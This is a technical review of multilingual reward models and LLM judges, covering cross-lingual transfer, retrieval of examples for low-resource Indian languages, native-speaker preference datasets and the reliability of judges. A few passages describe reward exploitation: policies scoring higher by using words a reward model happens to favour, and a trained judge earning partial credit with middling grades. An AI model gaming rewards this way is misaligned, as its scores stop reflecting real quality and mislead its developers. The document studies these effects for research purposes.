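Recognising a good answer can be easier than writing one. Someone who couldn't write a formal letter in Korean may still be able to tell which of two letters is more polite. A pair also gives a judge information that a single answer doesn't. With the same knowledge, GPT-4o found 26 planted errors when it could compare the altered answer with the original, and 9 when it couldn't.

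Small models can also be good at checking answers. *SLMJury* (2026) tested whether 16 judges could tell right answers from wrong ones on eight benchmarks. Phi-4, which has 14 billion parameters, agreed with the reference verdicts 89.6% of the time without special training as a judge, and a model with only 4 billion parameters reached 87.8%. But the best judges scored 92% to 97% on mathematics and only 76% to 80% on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. Deciding whether a greeting suits a funeral is more like the common-sense test, because a judge can't calculate the answer.

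Some of what a model learns in English also helps it judge other languages. Across the models in the Korean study, accuracy on the English RewardBench explained 81% of the variation in accuracy on ordinary Korean pairs, while scores on a Korean knowledge test explained 65%. After adjustment for model size, RewardBench accuracy still significantly predicted accuracy on the Korean pairs, but the knowledge test scores did not. EXAONE 3.0 7.8B, trained on a large amount of Korean text, did no better on the pairs than Llama 3.1 8B.

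The adjusted result is weak evidence because the study has at most 20 models and the F-statistics of its regressions, 2.3 and 2.7, are too low to rule out chance. Still, FsfairX, which was trained only on English preferences, ranked 90% of the ordinary Korean pairs correctly. It apparently applied what it had learned about relevance or completeness to Korean, but this didn't help it spot false statements about Korea.

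Transfer may also weaken in languages with less data. *Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding for Efficient Multilingual Preference Alignment* (2025) reports gains in Bengali, Swahili and Thai from rewards based on English preferences. However, *Relic* (2025) found that open multilingual reward models often gave unreliable scores in low-resource Indian languages, even when they did well in high-resource languages.

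Training can partly make up for a judge's small size. In *M-Prometheus*, Pombal, Yoon and colleagues (2025) trained judges partly on machine-written examples in five languages besides English. Their 14-billion-parameter judge scored 77.3% on MM-Eval, compared with 71.9% for GPT-4o, but GPT-4o led on M-RewardBench by 85.8% to 79.5%. *Mitigating Translationese Bias in Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge via Disentangled Information Bottleneck* (2026) reports that a judge with 8 billion parameters beat a much larger multilingual one on M-RewardBench. However, translated English pairs like those in M-RewardBench rarely test whether a judge knows anything about Indonesia or Korea.

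Training a model specifically to judge can also make it less flexible. *CompassJudger-1* (2024) found that some judges with high RewardBench scores did worse on other judging tasks and no longer followed those tasks' instructions. This is evidence against the idea that a judge has all the abilities of an instruction-following model and more.

Judging and answering do overlap, though. *Improve LLM-as-a-Judge Ability as a General Ability* (2025) describes a version of Qwen2.5-32B trained with a small amount of judging data. On general tests, it did about as well as the model's standard chat version. This suggests that the two abilities draw on much of the same knowledge, but it doesn't show which needs more.

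### One training recipe on four base models

If a judge depends on knowledge it had before it was trained to judge, the choice of base model should matter a lot. Pombal and colleagues tested this by training four instruction-tuned models of similar size on the same English judging data. Of the four, EuroLLM and Aya Expanse were developed with the most emphasis on covering many languages.

| Base model | MM-Eval | M-RewardBench | RewardBench (English) | Best-of-n win rate |
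|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 0.543 | 0.645 | 0.708 | 61.8% |
| EuroLLM 9B | 0.626 | 0.725 | 0.752 | 63.2% |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 0.590 | 0.733 | 0.753 | 60.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.646 | 0.782 | 0.777 | 61.4% |

Qwen2.5 beat Mistral by almost 14 points on M-RewardBench but by only 7 on the English original, so the choice of base model mattered more outside English. EuroLLM and Aya Expanse scored between them on both benchmarks. A larger share of non-English text in training evidently doesn't guarantee a better judge.

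Qwen2.5 had most of its judging ability before it was trained as a judge. It scored 0.780 on M-RewardBench before the training and 0.782 afterwards, while its MM-Eval score fell slightly, from 0.661 to 0.646.

This comparison can't show what kind of knowledge made some models better judges. The four models differ in their training data, age and general ability, and a model that reasons better may judge better in every language. The last column also makes the comparison harder to interpret. Each judge picked the best of 30 answers from a small model in French, Chinese and Hindi, and the column gives the expected win rate of the chosen answers against the small model's usual ones. EuroLLM did best on this measure, and even Mistral narrowly beat Qwen2.5.

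These results don't show whether a team choosing a base model for a low-resource language should prefer a strong general model or one trained on more text in that language. Hindi is high-resource compared with Yoruba or Irish, and a strong general model may have seen very little text in either of those two.

### A weak judge as a source of rewards

A judge with too little ability can do harm when its scores steer a policy. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Think Natively*, trained a small model with 1.5 billion parameters to solve mathematics problems in the language of the question. A program checked the final answer, and a judge compared the model's reasoning with a correct English solution that the same model had written. The judge gave a score from 0 to 1 for how well the intermediate results matched. When the format and language were right, the reward was

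reward = correctness × (1 + judge's score)

Correctness is 1 or 0, so the judge couldn't reward a wrong answer. It could only determine how much extra reward a right answer got.

The researchers then measured how often the trained model answered correctly and entirely in the language of the question. The training languages were Japanese, Korean, French, Portuguese and Thai. The others were English, Spanish, Arabic, Vietnamese and Chinese.

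| Judge | Training languages | Other languages | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.7% | 37.2% | 34.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 31.7% | 34.1% | 32.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 35.4% | 38.4% | 36.9% |

The policy did worse with the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge than with no judge, but better with the much larger DeepSeek-V3. All of the loss with the Qwen judge was in languages outside the training set. Zhang and colleagues attribute it to noise in that judge's scores.

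A difference of 1.5 points between two training runs is small, and Arabic may account for part of it. Even with DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the policy stayed in Arabic for only a third of the Arabic questions, so a change in that one language could shift the average noticeably. The experiment compares only two judges, which differ in much more than their knowledge of languages. Because the judge had a correct solution, it also needed less knowledge than a judge that works without one.

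Some developers avoid the risk by limiting where they use a judge. *ExTrans* (2025) trained a translation model using a judge's scores only when the model translated from English into Chinese, partly to reduce computation and partly because a judge's ability "is not ensured in low-resource languages".

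## Judging other languages with preferences learned in English

A team with tens of thousands of English preference pairs and none in Bodo, a language of north-east India, can try to judge answers in Bodo in four ways. It can apply an English-trained reward model unchanged, or show the model examples from better-resourced languages. It can also use the implicit reward of a chat model trained on English preferences, or have a judge model read the Bodo text and reason about it in English. All four methods need a base model that has already learned some Bodo from ordinary text, because it can't learn the language from English pairs.

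### Applying an English reward model unchanged

The simplest method is to fine-tune a multilingual base model on English preference pairs and then use it to score prompts and answers in another language, such as Spanish. This works if the base model represents relevant or correct answers similarly in both languages, so that features that raise the score in English also raise it in Spanish.

Hong, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment* with 86,000 English pairs from five datasets, which they machine-translated into Spanish, Italian, Korean and Chinese. They trained a separate scalar reward model on each version, using two base models of 3 billion parameters each, and measured accuracy on translations of RewardBench.

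| Test language | Llama 3.2, translated pairs | Llama 3.2, English pairs | Qwen2.5, translated pairs | Qwen2.5, English pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 75.0% | 79.3% | 75.5% | 78.1% |
| Italian | 73.0% | 79.0% | 75.8% | 79.0% |
| Korean | 67.3% | 71.6% | 68.5% | 72.8% |
| Chinese | 65.6% | 70.2% | 69.4% | 72.2% |

The English pairs gave the better reward model in all eight comparisons. Much of the advantage came from the Reasoning category, where the Llama model's accuracy in Chinese was 79.3% with English pairs and 52.6% with Chinese ones. In Chinese Chat, however, the Llama model did better with Chinese pairs, scoring 68.7% compared with 54.7% with English ones. Differences in taste between Chinese and English speakers can't explain this gap, because the test's labels also came from English.

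English pairs worked better than machine translations of the same pairs, but these results don't show whether they would also beat pairs written by Chinese speakers. Translation errors could partly explain the very low Reasoning score with Chinese pairs, since a small change to a calculation or to code can remove the difference between a right answer and a wrong one.

Hong and colleagues think that English training works well because it does less damage to what the base model has already learned. To measure the damage, they gave each reward model the same passage in five languages and stacked the five resulting vectors into a matrix. They then calculated

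f = σ₁ / (σ₁ + σ₂ + σ₃ + σ₄ + σ₅)

where the σs are the matrix's singular values, from largest to smallest. A value near 1 means that the five vectors point in almost the same direction. The English-trained models stayed closest to the base model on this measure, while the Korean-trained ones moved furthest towards 1. This fits the accuracy results, but it's weak evidence for the explanation. Vectors that match across languages could also help transfer, because a preference learned in one language would then apply directly to the others.

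Wu, Balashankar and colleagues (2024), in *Reuse Your Rewards*, avoided the translation problem by using human ratings from each language. The ratings covered summaries in English, German, Spanish, Russian, Turkish and Vietnamese, and conversations in English, Spanish and Russian. They trained a reward model for each language, then used it with best-of-n or reinforcement learning to improve answers in that language and the others. For some language pairs, human judges preferred the improved answers to the original model's more than 70% of the time.

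Using a reward model from another language sometimes led to better answers than using one from the target language. Wu and colleagues suspect that the foreign reward model was harder to exploit. For example, if certain Spanish words happen to be common in highly rated Spanish summaries, a Spanish reward model may learn to reward those words, and a Spanish policy can then raise its score by using them. A German reward model may have similar quirks, but for German words, which the Spanish policy rarely writes.

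To test this, the researchers tried to predict the reward models' scores from word counts alone. The counts explained 65% of the variation when a reward model judged its own language and 63% when it judged another. The difference is in the expected direction, but it's too small to explain much.

English was most often the best source language. Wu and colleagues couldn't predict which other sources would work well from the amount of training text, the language family or grammatical features. A reward model's accuracy on labelled data in the target language also did little to predict its success in improving answers, with a rank correlation of only about 0.1 for summaries.

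Later results, such as those of the Skywork reward model on M-RewardBench, support transfer to well-resourced languages. But neither early study included a language with little data, and Wu and colleagues warned that the pattern could differ when the source language has few resources.

*Relic* tested two open reward models in four low-resource languages, Bodo, Santali, Manipuri and Odia, using translations of three English preference datasets. The models averaged 52% and 53%, barely above guessing. In one example, a user asks how to hotwire a car. An 8-billion-parameter safety reward model ranked the safe answer above the unsafe one in English and Hindi. In Bodo it ranked the unsafe answer higher, scoring it −2.45 and the safe one −3.64. The model's preference for the safe answer evidently carried over to Hindi, so it probably failed in Bodo because it couldn't process the language well enough.

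### Showing the reward model examples from other languages

A reward model's score depends on everything it reads, so a team can try to improve its judgement by putting examples before the prompt. This is called in-context learning, and it doesn't change the model's weights. The hard part is choosing the examples. In the *Relic* experiments, random examples usually made little difference, and choosing the most similar ones lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy in Santali from 61.0% to 54.7% on one dataset.

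The researchers therefore trained a retriever, a small model that searches a bank of examples. The banks are in better-resourced Indian languages, such as Hindi and Bengali, and each example is a prompt with one answer, labelled good or bad. The training works as follows:

1. Compare text from the target language with text from each candidate language, using embeddings (vectors that represent the text's content), and keep the languages that are similar enough.
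2. Take a labelled answer in the target language and find the 25 nearest good examples and the 25 nearest bad ones in a chosen language.
3. Combine them into all 625 possible pairs of one good and one bad example.
4. Put each pair before the target prompt and have the reward model score the target answer.
5. If the target answer is good, pick the pair that gave it the highest score. If it's bad, pick the pair that gave it the lowest.
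6. Train the retriever to rank that pair above the other 624.

For the last step, let s(e) be the retriever's similarity score between the target answer and a pair of examples e. The loss is

loss = −log(e^(s(best pair)) / sum of e^(s(e)) over all pairs)

which is small when the retriever gives the best pair a much higher score than the rest. To judge a new answer, the retriever picks example pairs from each chosen language and places them before the prompt.

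The table averages the published accuracies over three datasets and two reward models. EPR is an earlier trained retriever that selects for relevance and doesn't contrast good examples with bad ones.

| Language | No examples | EPR | Relic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bodo | 52.6% | 57.1% | 63.5% |
| Santali | 52.0% | 53.9% | 64.9% |
| Manipuri | 51.2% | 54.7% | 62.8% |
| Odia | 54.9% | 61.0% | 68.7% |

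The abstract of *Relic* reports gains of 12.81 and 10.13 percentage points in Bodo, though it writes them as percentages. Both come from a single dataset and the smaller reward model, whose accuracy was 54.61% without examples, 57.29% with EPR and 67.42% with the new retriever. This was the most favourable case for Bodo. In the other five combinations of dataset and reward model, the new retriever beat the best alternative by between 2.2 and 5.6 points.

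Both parts of the method helped in a test with one reward model and one dataset. Average accuracy over the four languages was 57.8% with EPR and examples from the target language only. Contrasting good with bad examples raised it to 64.3%, and adding the better-resourced languages raised it to 68.1%.

It isn't clear how much of the gain comes from the reward model understanding the answers better. The retriever chooses examples separately for each of the two answers, so the reward model scores them after different examples, which could themselves shift one score relative to the other. The retriever has also learned from labelled target-language answers which examples raise or lower scores. It may detect a bad Bodo answer and choose examples that lower that answer's score, even if the reward model still doesn't understand the answer. A comparison with a simple classifier trained on the same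 labels would help separate these explanations, but the results only compare the method with other ways of choosing examples.

The method is also limited because someone has to produce those good-or-bad labels in the target language, although they cost less than preference pairs because each prompt needs only one answer. At 65% accuracy, about one pair in three is also still in the wrong order.

### Using the implicit reward of an English-trained model

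A team can avoid training a reward model if it already has a chat model trained on English preferences with DPO. *Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding for Efficient Multilingual Preference Alignment* applies such a model's implicit reward to answers in other languages but keeps the prompt in English:

reward = β log(π(y | x_en) / π_ref(y | x_en)) − α|y|

Here y is an answer in, say, Swahili, and x_en is the English version of the prompt with an added instruction to reply in Swahili. The last term penalises the answer's length, |y|, and α sets the size of the penalty.

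Suppose β is 0.1 and α is 0.001. A 300-token answer with a log ratio of 20 scores 2.0 − 0.3 = 1.7. A 900-token answer with a log ratio of 24 scores 2.4 − 0.9 = 1.5, so the shorter answer scores higher even though its log ratio is lower.

The researchers started with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model trained on English preferences. They translated 3,000 English prompts, had the model write ten answers to each, and scored the answers with the formula. They used the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each prompt as a preference pair for another round of DPO, adding a loss term to make the preferred answer more likely. They then repeated the process with the improved model.

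The rewards agreed with GPT-4o more often when the prompt stayed in English. The researchers compared the rewards' choices with GPT-4o's on 100 pairs of answers per language. Averaged over Spanish, Russian, German and French, agreement was 65% with the English prompt and 56% with the prompt in the language of the answer. When the model translated the answers into English before scoring them, agreement was 47%, no better than guessing. Translation may have removed or distorted the differences that the reward had to judge. A separate reward model trained on human votes from Chatbot Arena got 62%, but there were too few pairs to tell whether it was worse than the reward that got 65%.

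In another experiment, the researchers trained the model on English, Bengali, Swahili and Thai. GPT-4 judged how often its answers beat those of GPT-4 Turbo.

| Language | Before | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 17.4% | 24.5% | 32.1% |
| Bengali | 4.4% | 10.2% | 14.1% |
| Swahili | 3.4% | 5.0% | 6.3% |
| Thai | 14.2% | 27.8% | 29.6% |

The win rate roughly doubled in Thai and more than tripled in Bengali, but rose by less than three points in Swahili. These figures aren't adjusted for length, and GPT-4 may favour longer answers. In the main experiment, on English and four well-resourced European languages, the average win rate rose by 12.7 points, but by only 6.0 after adjustment for length. The answers had also become a third longer, despite the penalty. The true gains in Bengali, Swahili and Thai may be smaller than those in the table. It is also uncertain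 how well GPT-4 can judge Swahili.

The Swahili result also points to a weakness of the method: the same model writes the answers and supplies the probabilities that score them. If it has seen little Swahili, all ten answers may be poor, and their probabilities may be a poor guide to which is best. The ordinary implicit reward, with the prompt in the target language, had this problem even in European languages. It helped less where the model was initially weaker, and barely helped in German. An English prompt helps the model understand the request, but the model still has to read the Swahili answer.

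### Reasoning in English about a text in another language

A judge model can write its reasons in a different language from the text it judges. Most models reason best in English, so a team can give the judge a Bengali prompt and two Bengali answers and have it write its comparison in English. The instructions and the rubric can be in either language.

*mR3* compares three setups: everything in English, instructions in the target language with reasoning in English, and everything in the target language. The researchers had a larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, produce example judgements in all three setups and kept only the cases where it reached the correct verdict in every one. This gave the three training sets the same tasks, so differences between the trained judges should mostly reflect the choice of language.

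The table shows Qwen3-14B's results before and after this training. INCLUDE is a set of multiple-choice questions, many about regional knowledge, and the figures are averages over its languages in classes 0 to 2 of the Joshi scheme.

| Instructions | Reasoning | M-RewardBench, before | M-RewardBench, after | INCLUDE, before | INCLUDE, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 88.4% | 89.1% | 69.2% | 69.9% |
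| Target language | English | 87.6% | 89.2% | 69.8% | 71.0% |
| Target language | Target language | 82.5% | 87.7% | 54.6% | 68.5% |

Reasoning in English still worked best after training, but the language of the instructions hardly mattered. Reasoning in the target language improved by far the most. It gained 14 points on INCLUDE's questions in low-resource languages, although only a few dozen of the 100,000 training examples were in such languages. The model seems to have learned a general ability to reason in the language of the question, which extended to languages that barely appeared in training.

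When the researchers trained the same model on English reasoning translated into the target language, it scored 57.5% on these INCLUDE questions, 11 points lower than when they trained it on reasoning that the larger model had written directly in the target language. A team that wants a judge to write explanations in Swahili should therefore be wary of translating English ones for its training data.

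Twenty native speakers of 12 languages also rated the judges' reasoning from 1 to 3. The trained judge's target-language reasoning scored 2.78 for factual accuracy and 2.67 for logic, compared with 2.06 and 2.05 for the original Qwen3-14B. The speakers described the trained judge's reasoning as more fluent and concise, and several preferred reading it to English reasoning. There were fewer than two raters per language on average, which is too few to conclude much about any single language. The ratings also measure how good the reasoning seemed to readers rather than how often the verdicts were right.

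A team may therefore have to choose between slightly better verdicts and reasons that local speakers can check. Reasoning in English can also hide errors in the original text, a risk that these benchmarks would mostly miss. For example, the two Irish sentences at the start of the discussion of preference pairs, one with *é* and one with *í*, both translate as "That is a wonderful relief". A judge that compares English paraphrases of them cannot detect the error. It can avoid this by quoting the Irish pronouns and discussing them in English, but only if its Irish is good enough to pick them out.

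### What English preferences can't teach

Wu and colleagues base their method on the assumption that a good English answer would still be good in Spanish. They consider this a mild assumption for most tasks but expect preferences to transfer less well where culture matters. Their own tasks provide little evidence about such cases, because a summary that misstates an article is bad in any language.

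The Bradley-Terry loss helps to show what English pairs leave out. Suppose that a reward model's score is a weighted sum of features, such as relevance, factual accuracy and the correct use of Korean honorifics. Training on one pair changes the weight of feature k in proportion to

(1 − P) × (value of k in the preferred answer − value of k in the rejected answer)

where P is the probability that the model gives to the correct label. English answers have no Korean honorifics, so the difference is zero in every pair, and the weight stays where it started. Real reward models don't keep their features so neatly apart, and one that learns to penalise rudeness in English may also penalise some rude Korean. But it has no direct evidence about which verb ending to use with an elderly relative.

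Facts transfer in a more limited way. English pairs can teach a reward model to prefer true statements in any language it handles well, but this helps only if the model can distinguish true statements from false ones. More English pairs probably wouldn't have helped reward models catch the planted errors in the Korean study unless those pairs mentioned the same facts about Korea.

Idiom is even harder to judge. An answer can be grammatical and accurate but read like a word-for-word translation from English. Chatbots trained mostly on English are likely to write such answers, and an English-trained reward model's training data has no examples of them marked as worse. The model may even score them higher if their structure resembles that of good English answers.

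A reward model may wrongly apply social norms learned from English preferences to other languages. If English labellers reward blunt advice, the model may favour bluntness in a language whose speakers find it rude. Examples from a related language can help only if its speakers share the norm, and *Relic* selects languages by the similarity of their text embeddings, which doesn't guarantee that they do. Translated benchmarks wouldn't reveal the mistake either, so finding it requires prompts and judgements from people who speak the language.

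## Preference labels from native speakers

When a team collects preference labels from native speakers, the prompts, answers and labellers it chooses affect what a reward model can learn.

### Prompts and answers

Real users' prompts show what people ask chatbots, but most are in languages that already have many chatbot users. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) took its non-English prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that ChatGPT users shared before April 2023. Of the dataset's 40,476 pairs, only 8,063 are in languages other than English, and 30% of those are in Chinese. Only one of the 13 languages, Indonesian, is below class 4 in the Joshi scheme, and it has about 170 pairs. The Chatbot Arena votes that *mR3* draws on are spread just as unevenly across languages, since visitors to the site write their own prompts.

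A team can avoid this imbalance by having native speakers write the prompts. Wiyono and colleagues did so for many of the Indonesian prompts in IndoPref. They adapted other prompts, such as those on maths and coding, from teaching materials and websites.

For *MENLO*, Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues (2025) wrote prompt templates in English with gaps for details such as a country or a holiday. Native speakers from each region then translated the templates and filled the gaps. One template asks how to request a second helping politely at a friend's family gathering in a given country. This method produced similar prompts in 47 language varieties, including Kenyan Swahili, Nepali, Gujarati and Hindi written in Latin letters. Whitehouse and colleagues acknowledge that prompts written independently in each language would better reflect how its speakers structure what they say.

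Labellers compare answers written by language models, so their labels can only cover the mistakes those models make. Wang and colleagues used 17 models that were popular in August 2024. IndoPref's answers come from GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Llama 3.1 8B and Aya Expanse 8B, and MENLO's come from GPT-4o, Llama 4 Maverick and Gemini 1.5. A reward model that uses these labels is therefore trained on few examples of the subtler errors that newer models make.

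### What labellers do

For HelpSteer3-Preference, three to five people compared each pair of responses on a six-point scale, from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better", with no option for a tie. They could search the web but not use a language model. For the non-English pairs, Wang and colleagues required fluency in the language but not native proficiency, and told labellers to penalise answers in the wrong language. Labellers also had to justify each choice in 10 to 50 words of English. This is reasonable to ask of German speakers, but it could rule out many good labellers for a language like Bodo.

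Labellers for IndoPref and MENLO instead rated each answer from 1 to 5, and the two ratings in a pair determine its label. IndoPref has five answers to each of its 522 prompts, which makes 5,220 possible pairs, but the dataset contains only 4,099. The missing pairs are probably ties, although Wiyono and colleagues don't explain the difference.

Rating instructions can affect the labels as much as the labellers' own tastes do. IndoPref's rubric for sensitive questions gives the top mark to a response that keeps a neutral tone, avoids controversy, and either fully explains its refusal or suggests a better approach. A labeller who prefers a blunt answer still has to mark it down. A reward model trained on such labels learns the preferences of whoever wrote the rubric as well as those of Indonesian speakers.

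MENLO has 81,014 annotations for 6,423 pairs, or nearly 13 per pair, but only about 137 pairs in each language variety. Wang and colleagues report that Translated, the company that managed their non-English labellers, pays at least the local minimum wage, but they don't give a cost per label.

### Reading agreement figures

| Collection | Languages | Size | Labellers | Labels per pair | Agreement |
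|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3-Preference, non-English part | 13 | 8,063 pairs | Fluent speakers | 3 to 5 | Weighted kappa of 0.857, after filtering |
| IndoPref | 1 | 4,099 pairs | 17 native speakers | Ratings from two groups | Alpha of 0.965 for relevance and 0.862 for fluency |
| MENLO | 47 varieties | 6,423 pairs | Native speakers from each region | At least 3 | Alpha of 0.84 |
| Chatbot Arena votes | 126 | About 140,000 votes | Website visitors | 1 | None, because each pair has one vote |

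Krippendorff's alpha compares how much labellers disagree about the same answer with how much their ratings would differ if someone shuffled them among all the answers:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the observed disagreement and D_e is the disagreement expected by chance. As with Cohen's kappa, 1 means complete agreement and 0 means chance agreement. Wang and colleagues use a weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements much more than small ones.

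IndoPref's alphas are very high, but they measure agreement on ratings of single answers, not on choices between two. If one group rates two good answers 5 and 4 and the other rates them 4 and 5, their preference labels are opposite. This disagreement barely lowers alpha if other answers in the dataset get 1 or 2. The relevance ratings also include easy cases, such as whether a maths answer is right.

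Wang and colleagues calculated their kappa of 0.857 after removing much of the disagreement. For each pair of answers, they kept the three labels that agreed most closely, then dropped the pair if even those were more than two points apart or if any labeller considered neither answer valid. The kappa therefore measures how consistent the remaining labels are, not how often fluent speakers agree.

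MENLO's results suggest that labellers don't agree less just because their language has less text online. Average alpha was highest in Swahili and Gujarati, at 0.85, and lowest in Czech, Russian and European Spanish, at 0.79. Whitehouse and colleagues list an agreement of only 0.54 for Pariksha, an earlier collection in ten Indian languages with human-written prompts. They attribute MENLO's higher agreement to its detailed rubrics and screening tests. In a pilot, even the researchers couldn't agree reliably when they rated answers in their own languages.

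However, MENLO's alpha is hard to reconcile with another result in the paper. 80% of pairs of ratings for the same answer were within one point, so the other 20% were at least two points apart. If alpha uses squared differences, D_o must be at least 0.2 × 2² = 0.8. The ratings have a standard deviation of 1.2, which makes D_e about 2 × 1.2² = 2.9, so alpha couldn't exceed about 0.72. Whitehouse and colleagues may have used a different measure of distance or calculated the two figures from different ratings.

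### Why judges do worse on IndoPref

Judges that do well on translated English pairs do much worse on IndoPref. The table gives accuracies from *mR3*, with English instructions.

| Judge | M-RewardBench | IndoPref |
|---|---|---|
| mR3-Qwen3-14B | 89.2% | 74.1% |
| Qwen3-14B | 88.5% | 73.2% |
| Nemotron Multilingual 49B | 89.0% | 68.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 77.2% | 70.0% |
| M-Prometheus 7B | 77.5% | 60.1% |
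| M-Prometheus 14B | 79.5% | 48.2% |

M-Prometheus 14B's low score probably reflects a technical problem more than poor Indonesian. The judge did slightly worse than guessing and 12 points worse than the 7-billion-parameter version, and its score varied by only about 0.1 points between runs. A judge would produce a result like this if it almost always picked the answer in the same position, or if it often failed to give its verdict in the required format.

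The best judge's drop from 89% to 74% needs another explanation. Wrong labels could contribute, but if they were the only cause, about 19% of IndoPref's labels would have to be wrong. IndoPref probably also contains more pairs whose answers are close in quality. Many of its pairs compare answers from two competent models, and a small difference in ratings is enough for one answer to be labeled as preferred.

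The mix of tasks explains little of the gap by itself. Wiyono and colleagues tested 12 judges, and translation was the hardest task for nearly all of them. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best judge, scored 58% on translation and averaged 74.3% over all ten tasks. Without translation, its average would rise only to 76.2%. No judge reached 85% on any task, so giving more weight to the easier tasks wouldn't produce a score near 89%.

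M-RewardBench's scores may be too high. Wang and colleagues point out that in the English RewardBench, preferred maths solutions put the final answer in a box while rejected ones put it after a heading. A judge can learn this pattern without checking the maths, and the pattern may well remain after translation. GPT-4 also determined some of the labels, which favours judges trained on GPT-4's preferences.

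Some of the gap may still come from judges' weak grasp of what Indonesians consider natural or appropriate. That part can't be measured with IndoPref, because each label combines relevance and fluency. Human labels in other languages don't seem to have helped. Wang and colleagues trained Nemotron Multilingual on HelpSteer3-Preference, but it did slightly worse on IndoPref than its English-only counterpart, which scored 69.6%.

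### MENLO's test of native-like answers

MENLO separates several qualities that a single preference label combines:

- **Fluency** covers grammar, vocabulary and clarity.
- **Tone** covers whether the answer is helpful, insightful, engaging and fair.
- **Localised tone** covers whether its expressions, humour and politeness suit the place.
- **Localised factuality** covers whether it is correct and complete about local matters.

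Whitehouse and colleagues tested judges on about 1,770 pairs of answers. Each judge graded the answers from 1 to 5, either one at a time or both together, and the researchers used the grades to decide whether the first answer won, lost or tied. Random guessing among these three outcomes would be right only a third of the time, so these accuracies aren't comparable with those on IndoPref.

| Judge | One answer at a time | One at a time, after three graded examples | Both answers together |
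|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.9% | 37.2% | 50.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 40.5% | 39.4% | 57.1% |
| GPT-4o | 42.9% | 45.9% | 58.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 41.7% | 44.0% | 59.2% |

Seeing both answers helped the judge much more than seeing graded examples. A judge that grades answers separately may give a 4 to two answers of different quality, but comparing them directly makes the difference easier to notice. Detailed rubrics also helped, but mainly when the judge graded one answer at a time.

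The researchers then trained two judges on MENLO's labels with reinforcement learning. For each pair, the judge wrote out its reasoning and two grades, and received

reward = points for the first grade + points for the second grade + outcome bonus − penalties

The judge earned 1 point for each grade that matched the human grade and 0.5 for each that was one off. It earned another point for identifying the right winner or correctly giving a tie. It lost 1 point for a missing or invalid grade and 0.2 for bad formatting. For example, if people graded two answers 4 and 2, a judge that gave 5 and 2 would earn 0.5 + 1 + 1 = 2.5 points, while one that gave 3 and 3 would earn 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.

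The outcome bonus was important. When the Qwen3-4B judge earned points only for exact grades, its accuracy was 58.3%. Adding half points for near misses lowered this to 51.5%, perhaps because the judge could earn them by giving both answers a middling grade. Adding the outcome bonus as well raised accuracy to 60.0%.

Llama 4 Scout, the better of the two trained judges, improved from 56.3% to 62.6% accuracy. Supervised training to predict the human grades raised its accuracy to 60.1%. It lowered Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 57.1% to 53.7%, possibly because it left out the reasoning that this model normally relies on. Whitehouse and colleagues describe Llama 4 Scout's agreement with the labels as comparable to that of human annotators, though it got the outcome wrong in more than a third of pairs.

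Judges had the most trouble with local facts, and reinforcement learning barely helped. Similarly, judges often missed false statements in the Korean tests with planted errors. Whitehouse and colleagues suggest giving judges access to search tools.

Training on MENLO's English pairs alone made Qwen3-4B worse, whereas English preferences transferred successfully in earlier studies. The results may differ because MENLO has only a few hundred English training pairs, and its questions about local customs are the kind for which English preferences should help least.

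The trained Qwen3-4B judge's accuracy ranged from 38% in Bengali to 82% in Turkish, with no clear link to how much data a language has. But each variety has only about 38 test pairs. Even if the judge's true accuracy were 60% everywhere, chance alone would often move a score by 8 points or more, and the gap between the highest and lowest of the 47 scores would be much larger. The results therefore don't show that the judge is worse in Bengali than in most other languages.

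A judge's errors matter more when its grades are used to train a policy. Whitehouse and colleagues used the trained Qwen3-4B judge to improve an ordinary Qwen3-4B model on every dimension except localised factuality. Native speakers of ten languages then compared the new answers with the original model's. They preferred the new answer in 55.7% of cases and the old one in 35.2%. In the same languages, the trained Llama 4 Scout judge, which wasn't used for the training rewards, chose the new answer in 69.7% of cases. The average improvement was 0.86 points by its scores and 0.36 by the native speakers'.

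The policy improved, but the gain according to judges was more than twice what people noticed. Whitehouse and colleagues suspect that judges favour a caricature of native style. An answer full of local expressions might score well with a judge but sound forced to someone from the area. The ten languages were all relatively well resourced, so the gap could differ in Swahili or Nepali.

### Whether communities prefer different answers

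Even accurate labels from one community might not suit another. To test this, researchers need to show the same answers to people in several countries. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) did this in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, with nationally representative samples totaling 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Professional translators prepared the text in French, Italian, Portuguese and Hindi.

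Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts and chose among four answers to each. One was a language model's usual answer, and the researchers had selected the other three to express different values. For example, one might reflect traditional or religious values, another secular ones, and the third a balance of the two. For other prompts, the answers contrasted an emphasis on economic and physical security with one on self-expression. Zhang and colleagues scored each choice 0, 0.5 or 1 and averaged each person's scores.

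In all five countries, most people's scores were near the middle, but a substantial share fell towards each combination of extremes, so the country someone lives in is a poor predictor of which answer they want. A French reward model that learns one average preference would therefore favor answers that many French people like less.

Some of this spread may be noise. If the two contrasts had equal numbers of prompts, each person saw about seven prompts per contrast. Someone who picked randomly among the three selected answers would average 0.5, with a standard deviation of about 0.15, so about a third of such people would score below 0.35 or above 0.65. A better test of differing values is whether people who choose traditional answers to half the prompts also choose them for the other half.

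Labellers also can't express a preference for an answer they never see. Zhang and colleagues had 21 language models answer the same prompts and found that nearly all leaned towards secular and self-expressive values in English. When a model wrote four answers independently, on average only 15% of the sets included a traditional one. Asking a single model to write four answers "that represent diverse values" raised the share to 60%.

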